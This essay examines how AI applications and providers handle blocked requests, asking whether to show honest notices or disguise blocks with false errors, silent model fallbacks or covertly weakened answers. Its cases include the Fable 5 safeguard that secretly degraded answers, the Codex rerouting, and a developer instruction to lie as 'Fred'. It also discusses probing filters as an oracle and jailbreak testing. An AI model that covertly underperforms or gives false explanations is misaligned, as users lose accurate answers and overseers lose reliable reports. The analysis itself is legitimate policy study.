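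A user who knows about the block can also contest it. If she doesn't know that a filter stopped the answer, she may complain that the bot doesn't understand English, but she won't ask anyone to review the filter's decision.

Finally, disclosure lets people judge the product fairly. Someone who reads "I didn't understand" will think the bot is less capable than it is, which is unfair to the model and the hosting company. If she knew that a safety rule had stopped the answer, she might decide that the bot was capable but too restricted for her work, and choose a product with different filters.

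These benefits depend on who the blocked users are. Someone trying to break into another person's account can also learn from a notice to look for help elsewhere, which is a reason against giving one. The argument is strongest for applications where most blocked questions are innocent. A web host's support bot is probably one of them, though nobody has published figures to confirm it.

### A question about an overdose

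Suppose a woman asks a pharmacy's chatbot, "My mother has taken more paracetamol than the packet allows. She feels fine. Do I need to do anything?" A filter flags the question as possible self-harm and blocks the answer. The bot replies, "Sorry, I didn't understand. Could you rephrase that?"

Feeling fine after an overdose of paracetamol (called acetaminophen in the United States) does not mean a person is safe. Many people feel fine in the early stages, according to a leaflet from University Hospitals Sussex, which advises anyone who thinks they have taken too much to seek medical help immediately. The antidote, N-acetylcysteine, prevents severe liver damage and death in nearly all cases if treatment starts early and the dose is sufficient, according to *Trends in Fomepizole Use for Acetaminophen Poisoning in the United States; 2013–2024* (D'Aloia, Smith and colleagues, 2025). The review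 *N-Acetylcysteine for Preventing Acetaminophen-Induced Liver Injury* cites a study of 2,540 patients who took the antidote by mouth. Liver injury developed in 6.1 percent of those who started treatment within 10 hours of the overdose, and in nearly 26 percent of those who started between 10 and 24 hours.

A few minutes of rewording would make little difference on that scale. The danger is that the daughter gives up and, since her mother seems well, waits until morning. "Something went wrong. Please try again later" is probably the worst reply for her, because it recommends delay. "I can't help with that" at least tells her to ask someone else. "A safety filter stopped this answer" also tells her that rewording may be pointless. Neither of these two messages tells her that the matter is urgent or whom to call.

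An honest notice and a useful referral are therefore separate things, and tests of real chatbots have found one without the other. Van Meter, Wheaton and colleagues (2025), in *The Goldilocks Zone*, put ten suicide-related queries, two of them about overdose or poisoning, to five AI tools between February and May 2024. They asked each query three times, for a total of 30 responses per tool.

| Tool | Responses with a policy-violation notice | Responses with a crisis hotline number |
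|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 17 | 0 |
| GPT-4, public version | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4, institutional version on Azure | 0 | 0 |
| Bing Copilot | 0 | 7 |
| Google Gemini | 0 | 29 |

The companies have since replaced these models, so the results don't describe current products. But the tools most open about their policies never gave the number, while Gemini almost always gave it without mentioning any policy. Gemini's response is clearly better for someone in danger.

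If the provider's record lists the category as self-harm, the pharmacy's bot can reply: "I can't answer questions about overdoses. Contact emergency services or a poison centre now, even if the person feels well." This is true, and it leaves out the filter because the daughter needs the emergency advice more. If the record gives no category, the pharmacy could still add a line about emergencies to every refusal.

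### A rule for the model that doesn't reach the screen

Anthropic has adopted a similar principle for its own models. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave and which the company uses in training (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic asks Claude to tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look elsewhere. If Claude helps with only part of a task, it should say so rather than secretly give a weaker answer. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sums this up as being transparent about holding back, and calls it a good rule for people too.

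Anthropic holds Claude to a stricter standard of honesty than most people follow. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's instruction that Claude avoid even white lies, such as pretending to love a disappointing gift. Anthropic wants honesty to work much like an absolute rule, although it isn't one. Claude itself would break this standard if it wrote "I didn't understand" to avoid an awkward refusal, but would meet it by writing "I can't help with that."

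But the constitution governs only what Claude writes. When the classifier stops the hosting customer's question, Claude writes nothing, and the sentence on her screen comes from the company's code. Even if Claude writes a refusal that follows the constitution, the code can discard it and display "Something went wrong". A fallback model doesn't solve this, because Anthropic's server sends it the same request, and it can't tell the customer about the switch unless the request mentions it. The Model Spec, OpenAI's counterpart to the constitution, has the same limit.

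The principle doesn't automatically apply to the provider's other decisions either. Fortune reported that Fable 5 at first weakened some answers about AI development without telling the user, which Anthropic asks Claude not to do.

### How much a notice should tell

A developer who wants to be open still has to decide how much to include. The hosting company could build its notice up one sentence at a time:

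| What the user learns | Possible wording | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| A block occurred | "An automatic safety filter stopped this answer." | Code that separates blocks from errors |
| Whose rule it was | "The filter belongs to the company that supplies our AI." | A record of which filter acted |
| The policy area | "It looks for requests related to hacking." | A category from the provider |
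| Whether rewording may help | "Rewording may not help. A new chat sometimes does." | Some idea of what triggered the block |
| How to contest it | "If this looks like a mistake, send us reference 4821." | A stored record and someone to review it |

The first sentence alone is enough to stop the customer from searching for a clearer wording, but it may be inaccurate. OpenAI's `cyber_policy` error can result from earlier traffic, possibly from a different user, rather than from a filter flagging the customer's question. In that case, "Our AI supplier has temporarily restricted this service" would be accurate.

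Telling users whose rule blocked an answer mainly helps those who can act on the information. For instance, asking an administrator for an exception helps an employee who uses Moveworks only if Moveworks's own filter blocked the answer. A shopper has little use for the information, although it might stop her from blaming the shop's staff.

Naming the policy area helps users recognise when the filter has made a mistake. A customer who learns that the filter screens for hacking will see why her question about logins triggered it. But if the provider gives no category, a developer who guesses one risks making another false statement. Some categories would also embarrass an innocent person whose colleagues can see her screen.

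Advice about rewording is the hardest part of the notice to give honestly, because the developer often doesn't know what triggered the filter. It is also the most useful part to someone trying to get past the filter. A way to contest the block is worth including only if somebody reads the complaints, because otherwise the company is promising a review that won't happen.

A developer can leave out any of the five sentences without being dishonest, as long as the rest doesn't suggest something false. The user's practical needs are a good reason to tell her about the block and, where a review exists, how to ask for one. They support including the other three sentences only when the developer has reliable information and the user can act on it.

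### Whether a notice accuses innocent people

Many blocked users have done nothing wrong, and a safety notice can sound like an accusation. In tests by Van Meter and colleagues, GPT-4 answered some of the queries with a notice that began "This content may violate our content policy". Several queries were copied word for word from the searches of people later hospitalised for suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Although it could hurt someone in that position to read that their words might break the rules, the notice was also useful because it invited feedback from anyone who thought it was a mistake.

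The accusation comes from the wording, so a developer can remove it without hiding the block. "Your message violates our safety policy" accuses the user and presents the filter's uncertain result as fact. "An automatic filter stopped this answer. It sometimes stops harmless questions" describes only the software's behavior. Anthropic's `cyber` classifier, for example, does sometimes stop harmless questions.

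For the hosting customer, the bot could add a next step: "You can see recent logins in your account settings, or our support team can check for you." The developer can write such messages in advance for common security questions, so they don't depend on the blocked model. Researchers can test whether users find this wording less insulting.

False explanations can be insulting too. A customer who reads "Could you rephrase that?" may conclude that she expressed herself badly.

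## The case for letting developers choose the wording

The main argument for letting developers choose the wording is that they usually know who their readers are, while the provider's engineers can't see them. A notice that suits a web host's customers may not suit other people who run into the same filter. A ten-year-old using a homework helper may not know what an automatic filter is, and a hospital patient who reads that a safety system was triggered may think something is wrong with her.

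### What the developer knows

Providers write their error codes and explanations for programmers. If a school's developer displayed an Azure error unchanged, a pupil who had asked about a battle might read that her prompt contained violence of medium severity. She could do nothing with that information, and her parents might wonder what she had typed.

A provider's message can also be wrong about the person reading it, as when someone else's traffic triggers OpenAI's `cyber_policy` error.

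Developers also have a fair claim to choose the wording because they take the blame for it. When a bot frightens a patient, she complains to the hospital, not to the model's maker. A German court similarly held two doctors responsible for their practice's chatbot.

Some developers need to keep their suppliers confidential, because a contract requires it or because they don't want competitors to know which model they use. Anthropic's sample message, "Claude was unable to process this request", reveals the supplier by naming Claude.

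The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, gives several examples of adapting an answer to its audience (OpenAI, 2025). In one, a developer has set up a maths tutor that must not give students the solution. If a student orders it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem, the model should offer to work through it with the student. In another, someone asks a recipe app's bot for sports news, and the bot replies that its expertise is in cooking. When someone asks whether the tooth fairy is real, the model should say that some people believe in it and some don't, because a child may be listening. In each case the model holds something back or softens it without saying anything false.

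### A bot called Fred

The Model Spec goes further and lets a developer tell the model to say something false. OpenAI ranks instructions by authority. Its own instructions, at the root and system levels, come first, followed by developers' instructions, then users', then guidelines, which the model can set aside when the context suggests it. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority.

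The rule "Do not lie" is a default at the user level. It covers false statements and deliberate omissions that would materially change what the user believes. Because developers rank above users, a developer can override the rule, but only with an explicit instruction.

OpenAI illustrates this with a company that has fine-tuned GPT-4, training it further on its own data, and named the resulting bot Fred. The company doesn't want users to know that Fred is built on GPT-4, so it tells the bot to "say that you don't know and/or lightly deflect" if they ask. A user asks whether GPT-4 powers the bot and tells it to ignore any instructions to hide its identity. OpenAI marks this reply as correct: "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred."

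The first half of that reply is false, since the company told Fred in its instructions exactly what it is. The false claim was also unnecessary, because the company had allowed the bot to deflect. Either "I'm just a bot named Fred" or "I can't discuss which model I use" would have kept the secret without it.

OpenAI's ranking of outcomes puts a good answer first, followed by refusing to answer, lying by omission, lying by commission and, finally, revealing confidential information. OpenAI wrote the ranking mainly for conversations in which someone tries to trick the model into revealing a secret. Applied to the hosting bot, it would put "I can't help with that" well above "I didn't understand".

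The Fred example doesn't give developers permission to mislead people either. In a note beneath it, OpenAI warns that using the model's output to mislead others may violate its Usage Policies, the terms that bind its customers. The model should follow the instruction without judging whether it is truthful, even though the developer may be breaking those terms by giving it.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) confirms that the Spec covers the model and not the whole product, so the example also has limited bearing on most disguised blocks. The warning about misleading output may not apply to text a programmer wrote, either. Still, the example shows how much authority OpenAI gives developers over its models, and supporters of developer choice can fairly argue that control over an error message is a smaller power.

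However, the two falsehoods have different effects. Someone who asks Fred about a delivery still gets an answer, whatever she believes about the underlying model. The hosting customer gets no answer and a false explanation of why, which she then uses to decide what to do.

### Why the instruction has to be explicit

OpenAI doesn't let a model assume that it should lie. In another of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model never to use the word "delve" but doesn't mark the instruction as secret. If a user asks whether the model is allowed to use the word, the model should say that it isn't. OpenAI counts both refusing to discuss the matter and cheerfully answering "Of course I can!" as violations.

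The argument for letting developers choose the wording applies only when they have chosen it. It doesn't justify the many disguised blocks that come from defaults no developer chose.

OpenAI requires explicit instructions so that any departure from truthfulness stays "transparent and legible". This works well when the user gives the instruction. Someone who asks for invented unemployment figures for a satirical article knows that the figures are invented. But when the developer gives the instruction, it usually goes into a system prompt that the user can't see. The developer and OpenAI can then see the departure from truthfulness, but the user has no way to notice it.

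### The Model Spec of October 2026

OpenAI replaced that version of the Spec in stages. In August 2026 it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). On 29 October it published a larger revision, which OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents as a reorganisation around five values.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists honesty and transparency together as one of the five values, and summarises it as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Another value, human agency, means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Both values count against false explanations, because a customer who rewords a clear question three times after the application claims not to understand it doesn't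 know what her situation is and can't choose well.

However, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command fundamentally the same. He notes that explicit instructions can still override user-level principles. He mentions only users here, but developers still rank above users, so a developer can probably still give the kind of instruction that Fred received.

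Mowshowitz also found no change in the section on red lines, where OpenAI sets out its firmest commitments. In the 2025 version of that section, OpenAI promises people "transparency into the important rules and reasons" behind a model's behaviour. The promise applies to OpenAI's own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. OpenAI encourages developers to follow the same principle but doesn't require it, because doing so "may not make sense in all cases".

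The revision made a bigger difference to style. OpenAI removed most of its detailed style rules, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article in the German trade press, reports that style should now depend more on what users prefer. Even before the revision, OpenAI let a model adjust its tone from context alone but required an explicit instruction before it departed from the truth.

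### A telephone exchange that hid its faults

Designers have sometimes deceived users for the users' own benefit. Eytan Adar, Desney Tan and Jaime Teevan describe the practice in *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction* (2013). They use "benevolent deception" to mean deception that aims to benefit the user, not only the developer.

One example is the 1ESS, an early electronic telephone exchange that American telephone companies introduced in the 1960s. When the exchange failed to route a call properly, it sometimes connected the caller to the wrong person. The caller assumed she had misdialled, so she hung up and tried again. She got through with little trouble, and the telephone company kept its reputation for reliability.

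Like an AI application that responds to a safety block with "Sorry, I didn't understand that," the phone system hides a failure by letting the user think she made a mistake. But a caller who thinks she has misdialled will dial again, which was also the best response to the real fault. The comparison with disguised blocks depends on whether the false belief still leads the user to do the right thing.

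| What happens | What the person believes | What she does next | Whether it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exchange misroutes a call | She misdialled | Dials again | Usually |
| The bot "didn't understand" | Her question was unclear | Rewords it | Sometimes, by luck |
| "Something went wrong. Try again later." | The service is down | Waits | Only if the block was temporary |
| "I can only help with hosting questions" | The company doesn't handle break-ins | Gives up or looks elsewhere | Only if she finds help elsewhere |
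| A fallback model answers silently | The usual model answered | Reads the answer | Usually |

The silent fallback is most like the telephone exchange. The hosting customer learned how to check her logins, which was what she wanted. The benefit is less clear for a programmer who pays for a particular model, as the Cursor user's complaint about being sent to Opus showed.

The other three replies do worse because they either send her in the wrong direction or leave to chance whether she goes in the right one. How much harm they do also depends on what she asked. A caller who reached a stranger lost less than a minute. For the daughter whose mother has taken too much paracetamol, a message that recommends waiting could be dangerous. A developer usually writes one stock reply to cover all blocks, and so can't know in advance that the deception will be harmless.

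A better candidate for benevolent deception would be a counselling service whose bot says, "I'm having technical trouble, so I'm connecting you to a person," and does so immediately. The excuse is false, but it spares a distressed person from reading that her words set off a filter. However, the service could spare her that without saying anything false by writing only, "I'm connecting you to a person."

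The telephone company had fewer options because an exchange in the 1960s had no screen to display an explanation. An application can display any message the developer chooses. If a true message would help the user just as much as a false one, the benefit to her doesn't justify the false one.

### Tone, detail and cause

Most of the reasons for giving developers control concern tone or detail. A developer may want gentle words for a patient, simple words for a child, or no mention of a confidential supplier. These reasons don't justify giving users a false cause for a safety block. Similarly, a doctor can decide how gently to give a diagnosis and how much to explain at once, but this doesn't entitle her to name a different disease.

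The developer's concerns can each be met with a true message:

| The developer's concern | A message that respects it |
|---|---|
| The readers are children | "I can't help with that one. Try asking a parent or teacher." |
| The readers are patients | "I can't answer that here. The nurse on your ward can." |
| The supplier is confidential | "An automatic filter stopped this answer." |
| The provider's reason may be wrong | "I can't help with this. Our support team can." |

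A developer who can't tell a block from a fault, perhaps because the provider uses one error code for both, can still write "I couldn't get an answer to that", which is true after a block, a crash or an overloaded server. This message tells the user less than a specific reason would, but it doesn't suggest that her question was unclear.

Another objection is that admitting a little confusion sounds friendlier and more polite than a plain refusal. This may be true in casual use, but people act on the reasons that software gives them. In one of the Model Spec's examples, a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. OpenAI wants the model to say it can't quite make out the label and ask for the medicine's name. It counts a bare "I can't answer that" as a violation, because the user needs the real reason to know what to do.

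The reason helped the first user only because it was true. If the photograph were sharp and a filter had blocked the answer, "I can't quite make out the label" would sound just as friendly, but the user might keep retaking the picture in better light.

This reply to the developers' case rules out stating false causes, but it doesn't require a developer to mention the filter. The developer's knowledge of its users is a good reason to defer to it on whether to do so, at least when someone has thought about the wording.

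### Whether dissatisfied customers will leave

Developers might still misuse their freedom, but OpenAI says in the 2025 Spec that it gives them broad latitude because it trusts that those who impose overly restrictive rules on users will be "less competitive in an open market".

Competition puts some pressure on a developer who disguises blocks. The hosting customer can tell that the bot was useless, even if she doesn't know why. If enough customers complain or leave, the company has a reason to improve its bot. It might adjust the system prompt or add a fallback model, either of which could leave fewer questions unanswered.

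But this pressure rewards companies for answering more questions, not for explaining why they can't answer others. Suppose two hosting companies use the same model and the same filter, which blocks 3 in every 100 harmless questions. One company's bot says that a safety filter stopped the answer, and the other's says that it didn't understand. Customers may conclude that the first company is too restrictive and that the second has a slightly slow bot, even though both bots answer the same questions. If customers dislike restrictions more than poor comprehension, the honest company will lose business to the other.

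A silent fallback creates even less pressure, because the user sees nothing wrong. Her answers may be weaker than those from the model she chose, but she doesn't see that model's answers and so can't compare them.

OpenAI's argument also concerns rules that the developer imposes, but a safety block enforces the provider's rule. A customer who moves to another web host may run into the same filter. To avoid it, she would have to choose a company that uses another provider, but she doesn't know which provider caused the problem, and a bot with Fred's instructions wouldn't tell her.

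OpenAI points out that people who want more openness can always get a transparent experience in its own consumer products. The hosting customer could ask ChatGPT how to spot a stranger's login and might get a good general answer. But she would first have to realise that the bot had been able to understand her question. She thinks she worded it badly, so she has no particular reason to try the same words elsewhere. ChatGPT also can't see her hosting account unless someone connects it.

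Many people can't easily switch to another assistant. An employee uses the one her employer bought, and a patient uses the one on the hospital's website. Few customers of a web hosting company would move their website to another host because of one bad conversation with the company's bot.

The market argument works better for people who can see what happened. Programmers who use Cursor, for example, can check their usage records. Companies that buy chatbot software can run test questions and inspect the logs before they sign a contract, and they could insist on accurate messages for blocked answers. But an employer's interests differ from those of its staff, and it may be content with a bot that hides its blocks if fewer people complain.

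## The case for hiding some blocks from people who probe them

People trying to get past a safety filter learn from an accurate message about a block that the filter caught their request. Defenders of hidden blocks argue that if a provider withholds this information, it can use a narrower filter, which catches fewer innocent people.

### What a visible block gives away

A single block reveals little, but someone who sends hundreds of requests and sees which ones are blocked can work out roughly where the boundary lies and stay just inside it. A provider that expects this has to block a wide margin around the requests it wants to stop, including many harmless questions.

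Suppose a filter gives every request a suspicion score from 0 to 100. Out of a million requests, the few dangerous ones score above 90, along with 50 harmless ones. Another 5,000 harmless requests score between 70 and 90. If the blocks are hidden, the provider can stop everything above 90 and block only 50 harmless requests. If the blocks are visible, some adversaries will learn to keep their scores below 90. The provider then has to lower its limit to catch them, and a limit of 70 blocks 5,050 harmless requests. In practice, the number of extra harmless requests blocked depends on how many look a little like dangerous ones, and in biology and computer security a great many do.

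The argument depends on the block staying hidden. An empty reply would reveal the block, so the provider has to return something that passes for a normal answer. Innocent people who are blocked by mistake won't know either, so the argument is strongest when there are very few of them and a worse answer does them little harm.

### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic tried this approach in June 2026. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 for general use, along with Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer restrictions for vetted partners. In its launch announcement, Anthropic described classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means using one model's answers to train another. Users of Anthropic's apps saw a notice whenever one of these classifiers stopped a request.

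Anthropic disclosed a fourth safeguard in the model's system card, a 319-page document about its safety tests. It applied to requests about building the most advanced language models, such as setting up a model's initial training, linking many machines for that training, or designing AI chips. Anthropic wrote that this safeguard "will not be visible to the user" and that no other model would take over. Anthropic has since rewritten the passage, but Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, an essay by Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on openly available models, quotes the original wording.

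Fable 5 would answer these requests itself, but less well. Anthropic said it could weaken the model by changing the text the model receives, adjusting its internal activity while it writes, or slightly changing its trained parameters. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations.

Suppose a graduate student asks how to spread a small training run over several machines, and the safeguard wrongly flags her as a rival laboratory. She gets a plausible design that runs slowly. She may spend days looking for the fault in her own code, or conclude that Fable 5 isn't good at this kind of work. This fits the definition of a disguised block, except that the provider disguises it rather than the application. The application's developer can't tell her about the block because there is no refusal to detect.

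The revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures. Users would have taken these for ordinary errors. Anthropic investigated because the failures came with signs of distress in the model, and it found no increase in those signs in the version it launched.

Anthropic originally explained why it wanted to restrict these requests, but not why it wanted to hide the restriction. It worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", although it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms already banned using Claude to build competing models, but a technical safeguard would also work against people willing to break them.

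A spokesperson later added a national-security reason, which Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*. Anthropic didn't want foreign adversaries to use Claude to catch up with the United States and its allies in advanced chips and the software that runs on them. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz notes that terms of service and bans on individual accounts are almost useless against such adversaries.

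### Objections to the restriction and to the secrecy

Critics responded within hours of the release, and some opposed the restriction itself, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried, increasing the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease that involved AI would suffer. Both objections would apply equally to a visible block.

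Lambert also objected to the secrecy. He thought Anthropic was within its rights to restrict cybersecurity and biology openly, and asked why it hadn't built a similar visible classifier for AI research. He called a model that becomes less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned". He builds models for a living, and wrote that he could no longer trust the best available model in his own field. He also worried about what might come next, such as a model silently manipulating a workplace because it classified the work as unsafe, though he acknowledged that Anthropic hadn't done this.

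Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the safeguard "secret sabotage". He said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopolistic behaviour. In another post, quoted in *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, he emphasised the words "without telling the user".

Ball's first point shows a drawback of hiding blocks that the argument about probing leaves out. Anthropic had a commercial interest in slowing its rivals, and outsiders couldn't check which requests the safeguard affected, so they had to take the company's word that it was narrow and meant for safety.

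### The apology and the visible replacement

Anthropic reversed its decision the day after the release. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right," a spokesperson told Goldman. The company then explained why it had hidden the safeguard, in a statement from its account for developers that Willison (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*. It had wanted to release the model quickly, but "visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust," and making them robust takes time. It could aim an invisible safeguard more narrowly and launch with very few false positives. Anthropic concluded that users should be able to see which safeguards exist and why.

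The replacement works like Fable 5's other classifiers. When it flags a request, Anthropic's apps visibly switch to Opus 4.8, and the API by default returns a refusal with a stated reason. Anthropic changed the system card to reflect this on 11 June.

Anthropic said that a visible safeguard is easier to work around, so keeping this one robust would mean more false positives while it improved the classifiers. Neither the spokesperson nor the developer account said how many more. The company also asked people to report mistaken blocks, which they could now recognise.

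Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, welcomed the visibility but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals. In a note added to his essay, Lambert praised the quick change but thought it didn't fully restore trust.

The new arrangement got little immediate testing. On 12 June Anthropic suspended access to both models after a US export-control directive, according to *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a page about the system card by the software company Bike4Mind. Anthropic later restored access, but the interruption makes it hard to compare false positives in the days before and after the change, and Anthropic's prediction that they would increase is still unconfirmed.

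### Whether the narrower filter was worth the secrecy

The argument about probing held up better than the safeguard did. Mowshowitz, one of the safeguard's critics, accepts that a visible downgrade works as an "oracle", meaning that anyone can use it to find out whether a request triggers the classifier, and that a provider has to make a visible filter much broader to compensate. He still thinks hiding the filter was the worse choice because of the effect on people who never triggered it.

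His reasoning can be illustrated with a million requests, of which the hidden safeguard would weaken 300 by Anthropic's estimate. But if people worried about secret weakening in 3 percent of cases, as Mowshowitz supposes, the senders of 30,000 requests would wonder whether a strange answer was sabotage. A visible filter ten times as broad would downgrade 3,000 requests, but those users would know what had happened, and everyone else could trust the answer they got. The 3 percent is hypothetical, but many people did refuse to believe Anthropic's estimate of 0.03 percent, and the company had no easy way to convince them.

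Anthropic could have avoided this worry by keeping the safeguard's existence secret too. But the public would then have had no evidence of its purpose or size, and a later leak would probably have caused even more distrust.

Mowshowitz also offers a partial defence, pointing out that every AI company trains its models to avoid certain topics and that users can't see the effects of that training either. But that kind of training gives everyone the same model, while Fable 5's safeguard picked out particular requests and gave the people who made them something worse than the product they had chosen.

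Evidence from Fable 5's visible classifiers suggests that a broad enough filter can withstand probing. Before launch, outside testers in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, and found none. Fable 5 also complied with none of the harmful single-message cybersecurity requests from one of Anthropic's external partners, even when the partner used 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short period of testing.

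This breadth also affects innocent users. At launch, most requests about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8, whatever their purpose. Anthropic found that 20.9 percent of Fable 5's attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of realistic programming tasks, hit a safety refusal. Across all use, the visible classifiers triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

That figure isn't comparable with the hidden safeguard's much smaller 0.03 percent, because a session can contain many requests and the visible classifiers covered much more common subjects. The difference therefore doesn't show how much of the visible classifiers' breadth came from their visibility. A direct comparison would need a visible filter and a hidden filter for the same subject, with equally determined testers trying to defeat each one.

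A provider can also monitor for probing instead of hiding its blocks. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, partly so that it can detect attacks spread across many requests. Users give up some privacy, but they still find out when a filter blocks their requests.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the late notices

Four months before Fable 5, OpenAI also gave some users a weaker model without notifying them. It released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its programming tool Codex, on 5 February 2026. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, reported that the model did markedly better on coding tests than its rivals but raised unprecedented cybersecurity risks. The same day, OpenAI announced in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that automated monitors would look for suspicious activity. It warned that the monitors might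 affect legitimate security work, and offered a programme through which defenders could apply for fuller access.

OpenAI sent some flagged requests to an older model, GPT-5.2. A paying user posted evidence of this in *Ask HN* (2026), a thread on the technology forum Hacker News. On the afternoon of 12 February, Codex suddenly became much slower and felt different, and the user turned on detailed logging and saw GPT-5.2 named as the model in the response. According to a later comment, the switch happened again even after the user had verified their identity.

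The log included no reason for the switch. A participant in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, passed on what appears to be a message from the company. The message confirmed that security checks were causing the rerouting, and promised notices throughout Codex and a link to the access programme.

On 17 February, an OpenAI engineer added a formal notification to the Codex code for when Codex switches to a different model from the one requested. According to Rao's *Feat: add model reroute notification*, it records the requested model, the replacement and the reason, and the only reason listed was high-risk cyber activity. The change built on an earlier warning, so some users may have seen a message before that date. Later that day, the engineer changed how Codex detects a switch to make false notifications less likely, according to *Commit graph* (2026), a copy of the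 project's change log.

The rerouting had therefore begun by 12 February, and the formal notification followed five days later. A change to the code doesn't show when the notice reached every user, but at least one rerouted OpenAI user learned of the rerouting from a log.

This case is a poor test of the probing argument. OpenAI didn't defend silence as a security measure in its announcement, and the response named the real model, so a capable adversary could have found the switch as easily as the user did. The missing notice looks more like a feature OpenAI hadn't finished. The case does show that a silent switch can be hard to hide, since the user noticed the change in speed and manner before seeing any log.

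OpenAI's API now reports such blocks with the `cyber_policy` error. The current guide covers two specialised models, GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber, and says that Codex has separate safeguards. OpenAI suspends an individual user only after human review and warnings.

| Case | What happened to a flagged request | What the person saw | What the response contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 at launch, AI development | Fable 5 answered with reduced ability | A normal answer | No refusal and no change of model |
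| Fable 5 after the reversal | Opus 4.8 answered in the apps; the API blocked by default | A notice in the apps | A reason and a category on the API |
| Codex on 12 February | GPT-5.2 answered | A normal answer | The name GPT-5.2 |
| OpenAI's API now | The request fails | Whatever the application displays | The error `cyber_policy` |

### Why the argument is weaker for application developers

Anthropic and OpenAI were dealing with their own filters, but the hosting company from the earlier examples relies on Anthropic's. The company might defend "I didn't understand" on the same grounds, that an honest message would help hackers. But it can't offer its customers the main benefit of a hidden block, which is a narrower filter, because Anthropic has already set the classifier's boundary on the assumption that people will see the blocks. The customers would get as many false positives as with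 a visible filter, and a false explanation as well.

Some providers let developers adjust a filter's thresholds, so a developer could in principle choose a narrower setting and hide the resulting blocks. But a developer who leaves the settings alone can't claim this benefit.

Hiding the boundary in one application also leaves it visible elsewhere. A hacker with her own API account can send similar requests to the same model and receive the refusal, often with a category. Her results won't match the application's exactly because she doesn't have the hosting company's instructions to the model. She may also prefer the company's bot because it's free and doesn't require giving the provider her name or payment details. Hiding the block in the application therefore still offers some protection, but much less than when the provider itself hides it.

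The false explanation may not protect even that. Suppose a hacker suspects that the bot says "I didn't understand" after every block. She sends a clear request and thinks the filter is equally likely to stop it or let it through. The bot also misunderstands 2 in every 100 clear requests that get through. In 100 such attempts, she would see the message about 50 times because of a block and about once because of a misunderstanding. So when she sees it, she can be about 98 percent sure that a filter caused it. A plain refusal that the company used only for blocks would make her only slightly more sure, at 100 percent.

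The customer who only wants to check her login history doesn't do this calculation, so the false explanation fools her much more easily than it fools the hacker.

A truthful message can hide a safety block better than a false one. If the company running the application uses "I can't help with that" for safety blocks, topics outside its business and requests that need a human employee, a hacker can't tell from the reply which reason applied. The company can also withhold the provider's category and explanation for the block. Customers still learn that they need to look for help elsewhere.

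A silent fallback model hides the boundary better than either message because the hacker gets a normal-looking answer. It is a developer's closest option to Fable 5's original safeguard. But the answer may still reveal the switch, as it did to the Codex user. The developer would also be hiding the switch from every customer to mislead a few, a tradeoff Anthropic abandoned after one day.

### Developers facing organised abuse

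The security argument is much stronger when a developer knows that a group is attacking its service. Suppose 200 new accounts at the hosting company all send the bot variations on the same hacking request in one week. These requests reach the model through the company's connection, so if the company hasn't supplied user identifiers, a provider such as OpenAI could suspend the whole company. Honest customers would then lose the bot too.

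The company may also have built its own filter to spot linked accounts. Nobody else can see the filter's rules, and the company can make it narrower if the group doesn't know what triggers it. The probing argument therefore applies to the company just as it did to Anthropic in June 2026. Another reason for discretion is that a message revealing the detection could warn the group before the company has found all the group's accounts.

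The best response is to act against the suspected accounts and keep the block message the same for everyone else. The evidence of abuse is a pattern across many messages, so the company can limit how often those accounts send requests, require proof of identity, or close them all together once it finishes investigating. It can also attach an identifier to each user so that the provider can suspend the right person. None of these measures requires a false error message. If the company wants the group to notice nothing for a few days, it can show them the same plain refusal that other customers see, without announcing the investigation.

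The one argument left to a determined developer is that a convincing wrong or weakened answer might, for a short time, work better than any refusal against people who are almost certainly criminals. The group learns from a plain refusal that a particular request failed, and only such an answer would hide that.

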